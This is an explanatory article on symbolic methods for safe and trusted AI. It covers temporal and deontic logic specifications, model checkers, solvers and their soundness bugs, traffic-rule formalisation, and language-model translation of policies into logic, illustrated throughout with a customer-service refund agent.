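# Symbolic methods for safe and trusted AI

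## What symbolic methods are and what they promise about AI systems

Symbolic methods represent a system, or the rules it has to follow, in an explicit formal language and then reason over that representation by logic or search. In AI safety, researchers use them to write down what a system may and may not do, to prove before use that a design obeys those rules, to block actions that would break them, and to explain decisions afterwards. Most present-day AI instead learns its behaviour from data and stores it as numbers.

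Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can call three tools: one looks up an order, one asks the customer for confirmation, and one issues a refund. The agent must not issue a refund before the customer confirms. An engineer can write this rule as a condition in a program or as a line of logic, and anyone who reads the notation can find the line, change it and predict the effect. The shop could instead put the rule into the agent's instructions in English, or train the agent on conversations in which staff followed it. The rule then works only through the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no line enforces it. Even if the agent has followed the rule in every conversation so far, nobody can tell from the weights whether it will in the next one. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes a deep neural network, crudely, as a complex structure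 of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely ever to write.

An explicit representation is readable because it leaves most things out. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a traffic light, whose three colours stand in for the positions, speeds and intentions of everyone at a junction. A driver can act on them in an instant. But once two different situations share a symbol, no later reasoning can distinguish them, so a conclusion can follow correctly from the representation and still be false of the junction. Learned models keep far more of the detail, so Sun expects explicit logic to do less of the computing inside AI systems and to matter more at their boundary, where people specify, verify and regulate what the systems do. Sun's essay doesn't test this argument experimentally, but it fits the refund agent well,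 because the shop wants the language model for the conversation and the logic for the rule.

The field joins two older lines of work, symbolic AI and program verification. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1955–56, proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* by manipulating symbols, and programs in this tradition dominated AI research until the mid-1990s. Program verification began separately in the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and C.A.R. Hoare attached logical assertions to programs. By 2016 it had produced seL4, an operating-system kernel mathematically checked against a formal specification, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) presented as a foundation for AI systems. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia and colleagues, 2016) set out five challenges in verifying learned systems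 this way, including how to model the environment and how to state the requirement formally. Research has since spread to language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 onwards on specifying, verifying and enforcing their behaviour.

### What "safe" and "trusted" mean

King's College London leads the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, a PhD programme it runs with Imperial College London. On its website, in *Training the next generation of experts*, the Centre calls an AI system safe when its makers can provide "some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and trustworthy when the average user can have well-placed confidence in it and its decisions.

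The Centre's director, Elizabeth Black, sets a higher standard for safety in King's College London's *Reimagining AI Futures*. Black asks for formal, technical guarantees that the system will behave as intended and will not violate any safety constraint. If the refund agent made no errors in a thousand test conversations, the shop would have some assurance, but no formal guarantee that the next conversation would be error-free.

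For Black, trust in an AI system must be "well-placed". A persuasive agent can win a customer's confidence without deserving it, and that would not count as well-placed trust. Black also asks that the system be able to explain its decisions to people from all walks of life, that people know when AI is making decisions about them (on a mortgage, for instance), and that there be grounds to expect that the system won't cause harm or deepen inequality.

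The Centre expects symbolic techniques to serve both aims, largely because they use explicit models. People can verify such a model and guarantee that solutions derived from it are correct. They can also use it to produce explanations that users understand, and as a basis for working with the system. The Centre's *PhD programme* page lists logic and verification, automated planning, computational argumentation (the formal study of how arguments support and defeat one another) and norms among its two universities' strengths.

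The reasoning holds best where the system actually uses the explicit model to make the decision. If a rule engine refuses a refund, the rule that fired is the reason for the refusal, and the shop can show it to the customer. When a language model makes the decision instead, any explicit model of it is somebody's description of the agent, so the guarantee and the explanation are only as good as that description. Black proposes combining the two kinds of AI in hybrid systems that people could scale up and still verify. Some of what Black requires for trust may also be beyond logic altogether. Wing points out that nobody has yet formalised properties such as transparency or ethics, that perhaps nobody can, and that people can verify only what they have formalised.

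### System model, specification and verifier

A symbolic guarantee always has three parts. The *system model*, M, is a formal description of a system and its surroundings. The *specification*, φ, is a precise formal statement of what the system must or must not do. The *verifier* is a program that decides whether M satisfies φ, which logicians write as

M ⊨ φ.

"Model" in this sense is unrelated to a trained AI model. Wing writes P for the property and often uses a separate term, E, for the surroundings, so the task becomes E, M ⊨ P. If M is a self-driving car, E covers traffic, roads and pedestrians. For the refund agent, E would be the customer and the payment service.

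A workable M for the refund agent can be very small, covering a single order and three facts about it: whether the agent has looked it up, whether the customer has confirmed the refund, and whether the refund has gone out. All three start as false and stay true once they become true.

- Looking up the order makes the first fact true.
- Once the agent has looked up the order, it can ask for confirmation. A yes makes the second fact true and a no changes nothing.
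- Once the agent has looked up the order, it can also issue the refund, which makes the third fact true.

M contains nothing about how the language model chooses among the tools. It allows every sequence of calls that the tools themselves permit. The specification φ is that the refund has never gone out while the confirmation is still missing. In this M, that amounts to the shop's rule that no refund precedes confirmation. (Temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events, can express the rule directly.)

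Three yes-or-no facts allow eight combinations, and the agent can reach five of them. In one of the five, it has looked up the order and paid the refund without a confirmation, so φ fails. A verifier would return the run that leads there, in which the agent looks up the order and then issues the refund. This run is a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run that violates the specification, and the engineer can use it to see what to repair. If the engineer changes the refund tool so that it works only after the customer has confirmed, the agent can reach only four combinations. None of them violates φ, so M ⊨ φ holds. Because M does not limit the language model's choices, the result covers every conversation that M describes, including those no tester would have thought of and those in which a customer persuades the agent to try to pay immediately.

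Dantas and colleagues consider one plan at a time. They write a plan as a sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and ask whether it satisfies φ, written π ⊨ φ. This is a smaller problem than checking all of M's runs, but every plan the agent produces needs a new check.

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as holding does hold in the system model. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it confirms every property that holds. A program that answered "not proved" to every question would be sound but useless. For safety, soundness matters more than completeness. An incomplete verifier can waste an engineer's time by failing to confirm a correct design, whereas an unsound one can approve a design that allows the early refund. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) accepts this trade-off for a set of proof-checking programs, which may reject a correct proof but must never accept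 a false one.

Soundness and completeness are hard to keep once the system is a language-model agent. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that had both properties and also scaled, preserved the meaning of the original requirement in its formal terms, and still let the agent get its work done.

Three kinds of program do much of the deciding in this field.

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic and other data types can be made true. In a scheduling example from *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (De Moura and Bjørner, 2011), the solver either finds start times that fit every job onto the machines before a deadline or establishes that there are none. To prove a property, an engineer asks the solver to find a violation, such as a refund that passes a shop's checks but exceeds the price of the order. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such refund exists.

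A **model checker** decides whether a system model satisfies a formula of temporal logic and, if it doesn't, returns an execution that violates the formula. The count of reachable combinations above is a model check done by hand. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France founded the technique in 1981, as their Turing Lecture *Model Checking* describes.

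A **proof assistant**, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, checks every step of a formal proof that a person or an AI has written. In Isabelle, a small core program called the kernel checks each theorem, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author of the proof.

### Where a guarantee can fail

Even if a verifier reports M ⊨ φ for the shop with the repaired refund tool, the shop can still pay out money that no customer agreed to, because the rule or the system model may be wrong, or the verifier may be faulty.

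Real verified software has failed in all three places. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in what they call the shim layer, the thin code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. They found none in the verified protocols, although they searched specifically for them and mature unverified systems have many bugs of that kind. The proofs therefore seem to have been effective for everything they covered, but sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are too few to support percentages.

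The *rule* in the refund example has an easily missed gap. It requires confirmation but doesn't specify what the customer must confirm. If a customer agrees to a refund of £20 and the agent pays £200, the agent hasn't broken the rule. The agent could also pay twice after a single confirmation without breaking it. Similarly, IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out a request exactly once if the network duplicated a packet.

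The shop's rule is a simplified version of a more careful one in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that talk to users and call tools. Before cancelling, modifying, returning or exchanging an order, the benchmark's retail agent has to list the details of the action and obtain an explicit yes. The rule applies to "consequential actions that update the database", so whoever turns it into logic still has to decide which updates are consequential. *τ²-Bench* (2025) drops "consequential" and covers any action that updates the database, which is much easier to formalise. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) works with the same retail policy, so the shop's problem is close to one that researchers study.

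A mistake in the *system model* is harder to see, because every step of the proof is still valid. In M, the second fact becomes true when the customer agrees to the refund. The real program might set it whenever a reply contains the word "yes", so "yes, that's my order, but I want to keep it" would allow the payment. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were of this type. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would always return a client's whole request. Chapar's developers assumed that the network never lost or duplicated packets, but used a protocol that allows both.

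AI systems make this problem worse. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* observes that engineers prove ordinary software correct against a fixed machine model that they know in full, while the designers of an AI system know its environment only partly at best. Wing finds a further difficulty when M is a learned network. Such a network is meant to work only on certain kinds of data, so the proof has to start from assumptions about data that nobody has seen yet, and these may be the same assumptions that went into building the network. Wing suggests testing the assumptions separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it from there.

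The *verifier* can also be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by replaying it, but if the verifier reports that no run breaks the rule, as the shop hopes, there is nothing to replay. Philipp tested widely used tools against independent checks and found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the solvers was z3, the SMT solver that program verifiers such as Verus rely on. In its default configuration, z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for the problem of finding a set B, drawn from the numbers 0 to 3 and containing 0, whose union with itself has four members, although the set of all four numbers is a solution. A proof checker called drat-trim parsed the number −010 as −8, because it took the leading zero to mark base eight, and so accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. Philipp reported the z3 defects on 18 November 2026, and within three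 days its maintainers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix.

Sources differ on which of these faults is most worrying. The count by Fonseca and colleagues suggests it is wrong assumptions about the surroundings. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for language-model agents, and Philipp also regards specifications as the remaining risk once independent programs have checked the code, the proofs and the solvers' answers. The two faults are hard to separate for the refund agent because "confirmation" is both a word in the rule and a fact in the system model. An engineer who misunderstands it will probably get both wrong. A better verifier would not help with this, so somebody at the shop has to read the formal definition of "confirmed" and judge whether it is what the shop meant.

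## Writing requirements as logical formulas

The shop's rule requires the customer's confirmation to come before the refund. Ordinary propositional logic can express that both events happened, but not which came first. *Linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, adds operators for order. According to Dantas and colleagues, temporal logic dominates the literature on specifying what language-model agents may do and is also common in work on self-driving cars.

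### Traces and temporal operators

A *trace* is a sequence of moments with a list, for each moment, of the basic statements that are true at it. For the refund agent, let each moment be one event and let the basic statements be "lookup", "confirmed" and "refund", each true only at the moment when its event happens. (In the system model M these facts stayed true once they became true. Here the formula has to look back instead.)

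Four operators do most of the work, and research papers usually abbreviate them as G, F, U and O.

- *always* φ holds at a moment if φ holds then and at every later moment.
- *eventually* φ holds if φ holds then or at some later moment.
- φ *until* ψ holds if ψ holds then or later, and φ holds at every moment up to that point.
- *once* φ holds if φ holds then or held at some earlier moment.

"Not", "and", "or" and "implies" (→) keep their usual meaning, so an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first moment. The shop's rule becomes

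always (refund → once confirmed).

To evaluate it, one checks the part in brackets at every moment.

| Moment | Good trace | refund → once confirmed | Bad trace | refund → once confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lookup | true | lookup | true |
| 2 | confirmed | true | refund | **false** |
| 3 | refund | true | confirmed | true |

The good trace satisfies the rule because it passes at all three moments. The bad trace fails at moment 2, where a refund goes out before any confirmation, and the confirmation at moment 3 doesn't fix this. Small changes to the formula can change which traces pass. If "eventually" replaced "once", the bad trace would pass. An engineer might instead try "(not refund) until confirmed", which rejects the bad trace but also rejects a harmless conversation in which the customer declines and the agent pays nothing, because "until" requires a confirmation at some point.

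The rule as it stands still lets the agent pay twice after one confirmation. Two more operators that look back close this gap: *previously* φ, which holds if φ held at the moment just before, and φ *since* ψ, which holds if ψ held at some point and φ has held ever since. The stricter rule is

always (refund → previously (not refund since confirmed)).

A refund is therefore allowed only if there has been a confirmation and no other refund has been made since. The other gap, where a customer agrees to £20 and receives £200, is harder to close because the basic statements in this logic are only true or false and carry no amounts. An engineer can use ordinary code to compare the two amounts and give the formula a single statement such as "the refund exceeds the confirmed amount", but the check then depends on that code being correct.

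Linear temporal logic also cannot model durations, as Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They instead use *metric* temporal logic, which attaches an interval to each operator and so can express "eventually, within five days".

### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement in 1977. A *safety property* rules something out. If a trace violates it, some finite beginning of the trace already contains the violation, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The refund rule is a safety property, since the bad trace has irreparably violated it at moment 2. A *liveness property* requires something to happen, and any finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. An example is "always (confirmed → eventually refund)". If a customer confirmed a month ago and has received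 nothing, the agent may still issue the refund tomorrow, so no finite log can prove a violation.

A program that monitors the agent can therefore catch a breach of a safety property when it occurs, but it can never report a breach of a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. "Every confirmed refund goes out within five days" is a safety property, because a log that shows no payment within five days of confirmation proves a breach. The shop needs a requirement like this because an agent that never pays anybody still obeys the original rule.

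Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "(Not refund) until confirmed" forbids a refund before confirmation, which is safety, and requires that confirmation eventually happen, which is liveness. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of infinite traces combines a safety property and a liveness property. The runs of real agents end, however, so Dantas and colleagues evaluate an agent's plan as a finite trace, where "eventually" means before the plan ends. A plan that ends without paying therefore violates "eventually pay". They also use "safety property" for any temporal formula that a plan must satisfy, which is looser than Lamport's usage.

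### Obligations and Chisholm's paradox

A temporal formula only classifies traces as acceptable or unacceptable. If the rule is "always not disclose" and the agent discloses a customer's data, the formula is false for that trace whatever the agent does next, so it does not rank reporting the leak above hiding it. Permissions are also hard to express as temporal formulas, because no trace can violate "the agent may offer a voucher".

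*Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, treats such statements directly. Op means that it ought to be the case that p (O here stands for obligation, not "once"). Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, O¬p, and permitted if it isn't forbidden, ¬O¬p. The standard system adds two axioms to propositional logic:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If p ought to imply q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case.
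- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

It also has a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. With K, this means that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is obligatory too.

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm found four sentences that sound consistent but that this system cannot accommodate. The same problem can arise with an AI agent that handles personal data. Let d mean that the agent discloses the data and n that it sends a breach notice.

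1. The agent ought not to disclose: O¬d.
2. It ought to be that, if the agent does not disclose, it sends no notice: O(¬d → ¬n).
3. If the agent discloses, it ought to send a notice: d → On.
4. The agent discloses: d.

Line 2 gives O¬d → O¬n by K, and line 1 then gives O¬n. Lines 3 and 4 give On. So the agent both ought and ought not to send the notice, which D rules out. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a program reasoning from these four lines could also prove that the disclosure was permitted. Any privacy policy might contain the first three lines, and the fourth only records that the disclosure happened.

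The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses an example about broken promises to show that the obvious repairs fail. Without axiom D, the agent still faces both On and O¬n, and the rest of the system makes everything obligatory. Rewriting line 3 as O(d → n) removes the contradiction, but the new line already follows from line 1. So does O(d → ¬n), under which an agent that leaks should keep quiet. If line 2 becomes ¬d → O¬n, it follows from the agent's disclosure alone.

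### Repairs and what they cost

One family of repairs ranks outcomes. In the semantics that Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, "n is obligatory given d" holds if the best outcomes in which d is true all include n. For the privacy policy, outcomes with no disclosure and no notice rank highest, those with a disclosure and a notice rank lower, and those with a disclosure that the agent hides rank lower still. Under this ranking, all of the policy's rules hold, and the fact of the disclosure contradicts none of them. However, the agent cannot infer "I ought to send a notice" from "a notice is obligatory given a disclosure" and "I have disclosed", because the best outcomes overall still contain no disclosure and no notice.

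Some logicians restore that step only when nobody can change the condition, as with a data leak that has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* illustrates the reason for this restriction with a man who is going to kill his mother but could still refrain. If the step were always valid, "if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently" would give him a duty to kill her gently. Keeping track of times doesn't solve the puzzle, since it also arises for standing conditions. For example, there ought to be no dogs on a housing estate; if there are none, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be signs; and there are dogs.

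*Defeasible* rules hold unless something overrides them. In Daniel Bonevac's 1998 version, the duty that follows from the facts takes precedence, so the agent concludes that it ought to send the notice and never derives the duty not to send it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this blurs the distinction between violating a duty and having it overridden. An auditor needs that distinction, because an agent that relies on a valid exception has done nothing wrong. The approach works well for ordinary exceptions, and *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes its use for traffic rules that conflict or admit exceptions.

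In 2000, David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced *input/output logic*, which treats a norm as a pair of a condition and an obligation rather than as a true or false sentence. The input is a set of facts, and the output is a set of obligations. The privacy policy becomes three pairs: (anything, ¬d), (¬d, ¬n) and (d, n). When the input is d, the logic keeps as many norms as possible without producing an output that contradicts the input. It sets aside (anything, ¬d) because the disclosure has happened, and then nothing triggers (¬d, ¬n). The output is n, so the agent ought to send the notice. But the output no longer includes the ban on disclosure, so a separate record is needed to show that the agent broke it. In harder cases, several equally large sets of norms survive, and somebody has to decide whether the agent follows one of them or only what they have in common.

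None of these repairs has won general acceptance. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) list fifteen challenges for deontic logic with several agents and don't regard the list as final. An engineer can at least test a chosen repair on a computer. LogiKEy, a framework that Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and van der Torre published in 2020, translates deontic logics into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, whose automatic tools then search for contradictions and unwanted conclusions. One case comes from European data-protection law, under which a company must process personal data lawfully and must erase data that it has processed unlawfully. When these rules are combined with a duty to keep lawfully processed data and the fact that some processing was unlawful, the standard system yields Chisholm's contradiction, but the logics of conditional obligation that the researchers tried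 do not. A consistency result shows that the rules can hold together but doesn't show that they are the right rules.

### A planner that avoids side effects

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made an early attempt to formalise a norm for software agents. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and from the problem of agents that obey orders too literally, such as a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steam roller and an oil slick on the highway, or a software agent that frees disk space by deleting files that nobody has backed up. They left harm undefined and gave the user two kinds of constraint for listing conditions worth protecting.

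The stronger one, *dont-disturb*(C), forbids the agent to make C false at any point if it was true at the start. With W₀ for the description of the world before the plan begins and Wⱼ for the description after its j-th action, the requirement for every instance of C is

if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C for every j.

This is a safety property that protects only conditions that held at the start, so the agent need not fix a file that was already exposed. The restriction makes any set of such constraints consistent, which is a technical advantage because no algorithm can decide in general whether constraints that simply demand C at certain times are consistent.

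The weaker constraint, *restore*(C), applies only at the end of the plan, so an agent may decompress a file to read it if it compresses it again afterwards. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over a restore constraint.

Suppose the user protects the condition "f is on tape or f still exists" for every file f and asks for more disk space. The planner considers deleting paper.tex, which has no backup. Before adding any action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. The computation this takes grows with the number of effects times the length of the constraint. Here the planner finds a conflict that it can't dismiss, because the file exists at the start, and it can't prevent the deletion from having its effect. It can either archive the file first or look for another way to free space. If no safe plan exists, it refuses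 the request.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that their planner assumes complete and correct information, a world that changes only through its own actions, and a predictable result for every action. The refund agent meets none of these conditions, since customers change their minds and payment services fail. The constraints also don't cover waste, trade-offs between harms, or the part of Asimov's law that forbids harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints to what humans do, but expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. They reported no experiments and called the paper "a call to arms". Its lasting point is that a planner can respect a list of protected conditions with modest extra computation, although someone still has to anticipate harms such as the oil slick and add the conditions that rule them out.

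### Traffic law

Legislators have already written down the requirements for driving, which is one reason researchers have formalised traffic law more than most bodies of rules. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated nine rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic. They collected the relevant passages from the traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, then restated each rule in precise ordinary language that a lawyer could check. They defined the basic statements from which the formulas would be built before writing the formulas themselves.

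Their rule on safe distance runs roughly as follows:

always (same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ not once within the last 3 seconds (cut-in begins) → keeps safe distance).

The "once" clause gives a driver three seconds to recover the gap after another car cuts in. "Safe distance" is itself a formula. If the car drives at speed v and the one ahead at speed u, and they can brake at rates a and b, the gap must exceed

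v²/2a − u²/2b + v·t,

where t is the reaction time. The first two terms compare the stopping distances, and the last adds the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. Using their settings (a = 10 and b = 10.5 metres per second squared, t = 0.3 seconds), two cars at 108 km/h need a gap of about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, the same formula demands 32 metres. The logic is exact in both cases, but whether a driver 20 metres behind has broken the law depends on a number that engineers picked. They also had to decide that congestion means at least three cars ahead in the lane at no more than 10 km/h, and that "slightly" faster means by less than 20 km/h.

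Maierhofer and colleagues then applied eight of the rules to recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63 per cent of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limits, and only 37 per cent obeyed all eight rules. About 95 per cent or more obeyed each of the other six, partly because no vehicle stopped, turned round or reversed. So the recordings tested two rules thoroughly and mainly confirmed that the others raise few false alarms. A self-driving car that obeyed every formula would drive differently from most of the people around it, and the data cannot show whether the drivers or the chosen thresholds are at fault.

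The later work on intersections uses numbers to represent right of way. Each traffic sign has a priority, from 0 for the green arrow that lets drivers turn right on red after stopping, through 1 for a stop sign, to 5 for certain priority roads, and the vehicle with the higher number goes first. Maierhofer and colleagues left out pedestrians, cyclists, trams, buses and signals from police officers, and they assumed an unobstructed view. These omissions are large because much of the difficulty at an intersection comes from people on foot and from what a driver cannot see.

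Coverage is still the main problem. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, found that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway rules, because encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions, each describing one driving situation. Laws also change on set dates and vary between cities, so hand-written formulas need constant upkeep. Jian and colleagues use a language model to derive the requirements instead.

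Even one traffic sign can need a good deal of interpretation. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty rules that German courts have read into Sign 295, the solid white line. A formula that encoded only "do not cross" would leave out most of the line's legal meaning.

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first wrote a rule with its vague terms left abstract, then replaced each term with a concrete definition and used a proof assistant to verify the step. A lawyer can therefore dispute the definition of "safe distance" without reopening the rest of the formalisation. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) argue for formalising even an incomplete set of traffic rules, because many rules are currently implicit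 in scattered parts of a vehicle's software, where nobody can review them together.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Traffic rules sometimes conflict, as when a car can avoid a collision only by crossing a solid line. Manas and colleagues describe *rulebooks*, which rank the rules so that a planner breaks a less important one to keep a more important one. A rulebook resembles Hansson's ranking of outcomes, but engineers use it to choose an action without needing a theory of what "ought" means.

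Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied the same idea to ethics in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and it consults a ranking of ethical principles when its ordinary plans no longer fit the situation. For example, an unmanned aircraft in an emergency might have to choose between endangering people and damaging property, and its ranking puts people first. A model checker examines the agent's possible choices and confirms that the agent breaks a principle only when every other available plan would be worse under the ranking. The proof doesn't check the labels the agent relies on, so if a field is wrongly labelled as empty, the aircraft could land on someone even though the agent followed its ranking correctly. Traffic researchers have adopted this style of verification for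 small sets of rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) cites an agent verified against three rules of the UK Highway Code.

### "Harm" and "reasonable"

Critics of formal specification object that the most important words are undefined, and legal texts support this objection. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) covers United Nations and European Union regulations that treat safety as the absence of "unreasonable" risk. Under a British statute, an automated vehicle travels legally if it does so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Such vagueness is often deliberate. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge a case when evidence is missing. An engineer who replaces "reasonable" with a number makes a decision that the legislature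 left to a judge.

Defenders reply that many useful rules contain no such words. The refund rule mentions a confirmation and a payment, and the backup rule mentions files and tapes. This reply is strongest where software produces the events, because the shop's system can detect whether it called the refund tool. It is weaker for driving rules. Even the ban on reversing needs a threshold for measurement error (Maierhofer and colleagues chose 0.01 metres per second), and court rulings complicated the solid white line rule, which had looked simple. The reply also does not help with harms that nobody foresaw.

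Engineers can also avoid defining a vague word by choosing a limit so strict that any judge would accept it. A car that leaves 60 metres where 30 would do has certainly kept a reasonable distance. But rules press from both sides, and the same motorway code forbids driving so slowly that the car impedes traffic, so extra caution under one rule can become a breach of another. The shop has an easier way out, at least when there is time. It need not define a "reasonable" goodwill payment if it can name the person who decides:

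always (goodwill payment → once approved by staff).

A formula can treat "approved" as an event in a log, which leaves the judgement to someone who can exercise it. This takes staff time and makes the customer wait. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres every second, which leaves no time for approval, so its designers have to settle on a number in advance.

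## Translating written rules into logic with language models

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote their traffic formulas by hand. Few organisations employ anyone who could do this for their own policies, but a language model can draft a formula from an English sentence in seconds. Researchers call this translation *autoformalization*. It would let the shop use a solver or a model checker without hiring a logician.

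The trouble is that a verifier takes the formula as given. Suppose the shop's policy forbids any refund before the customer confirms, and the language model returns

always (confirmed → eventually refund).

This is a well-formed formula of temporal logic, and a model checker can prove that a system satisfies it. But it requires the agent to pay every customer who confirms, and it allows refunds that nobody confirmed. Any proof the shop bases on it has the same mistake. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, because the model checker finds no violation in an unsafe plan, and they therefore see specification as the bottleneck.

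### How often translations are right

For this bottleneck, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language were semantically correct. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). *Planetarium* tested translation into PDDL, a language in which a user describes a starting situation and a goal so that a conventional planning program can work out the actions. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Since the same problem can be written in many ways, Zuo and colleagues converted each translation and its reference into graphs and checked whether the graphs matched.

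The lower figure is for GPT-4o without any training on the task. Of its translations, 96.1 per cent were grammatical and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the problem the user had posed. The higher figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, after Zuo and colleagues had trained it on the task. The models repeatedly added type declarations that the planning domains did not use, probably because published versions of those domains often have them. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake, so many of the errors had little to do with understanding English.

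Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The gap between "solvable" and "correct" matters more, because a team that checked only whether the solver accepted a translation would have approved nearly all of GPT-4o's output. Such measurements are also strict in that they count a translation as wrong if it differs logically from a single reference, even where the English supports another reading. Dantas and colleagues still found no study that reported a semantic error rate below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks.

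### From a policy document to a formula

Translation systems differ in detail, but most of them go through some version of five steps.

**Extracting the vocabulary.** A formula can only refer to things that have names. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a policy document and declares its variables and rules, which later translations have to use. For the refund agent, someone has to decide whether "refund" means that the agent called the tool or that the money left the account. A mistake here affects every formula that uses the word.

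*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses a language model to write rules in a restricted English that mirrors the logic, and a fixed program to convert the result into a formula. A rule against refunds before confirmation could become "not refund weakly until confirmed", where "weakly until" allows for the possibility that confirmation never comes. The conversion is exact, so any error of meaning must come from the language model's step.

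**Checking with a solver.** Quansah and Bonnah's system rejects formulas that no trace can satisfy, which would forbid everything, and formulas that every trace satisfies, which would forbid nothing. It tries to repair these with small edits. On requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices, 86 per cent of its formulas could be satisfied but only 28 per cent were equivalent to the reference, so about two in three of the satisfiable formulas were wrong by that measure. The system builds on Flan-T5-XL, which is old and small by present standards. A stronger model would presumably do better, but the solver's check would be no more informative. The backwards formula at the start of this section also passes the check, because some traces satisfy it and others don't.

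Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) state in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* that no score based on the solver's answer alone can separate a correct translation from an incorrect one if the solver returns "satisfiable" for both. Changing "greater than" to "less than" is often enough to produce such a pair. They scored several methods by the probability that a correct translation ranks above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The solver's answer scores 0.5 by definition. A vote among five drafts reached 0.863, and a language model they trained to judge translations reached 0.961.

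**Comparing several drafts.** The vote groups drafts that are logically equivalent. A solver treats drafts φ and ψ as equivalent if neither "φ and not ψ" nor "ψ and not φ" can be true, so formulas that look quite different can belong to the same group. Hou and colleagues ask for ten drafts of each sentence. When one group dominates, they take a formula from it. When the drafts are more divided, the correct translation may be in the second-largest group, so they ask a language model to choose between the top two. When the drafts scatter widely, they merge the two leading candidates or discard the example. They used the chosen formulas to train a model with seven billion parameters. Training raised the share of its first drafts that matched the reference from 16 to 44 per cent on FOLIO, a benchmark of reasoning problems in English. Agreement among drafts is useful evidence, but a model that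 misreads "confirm" in the same way ten times will produce one large, wrong group.

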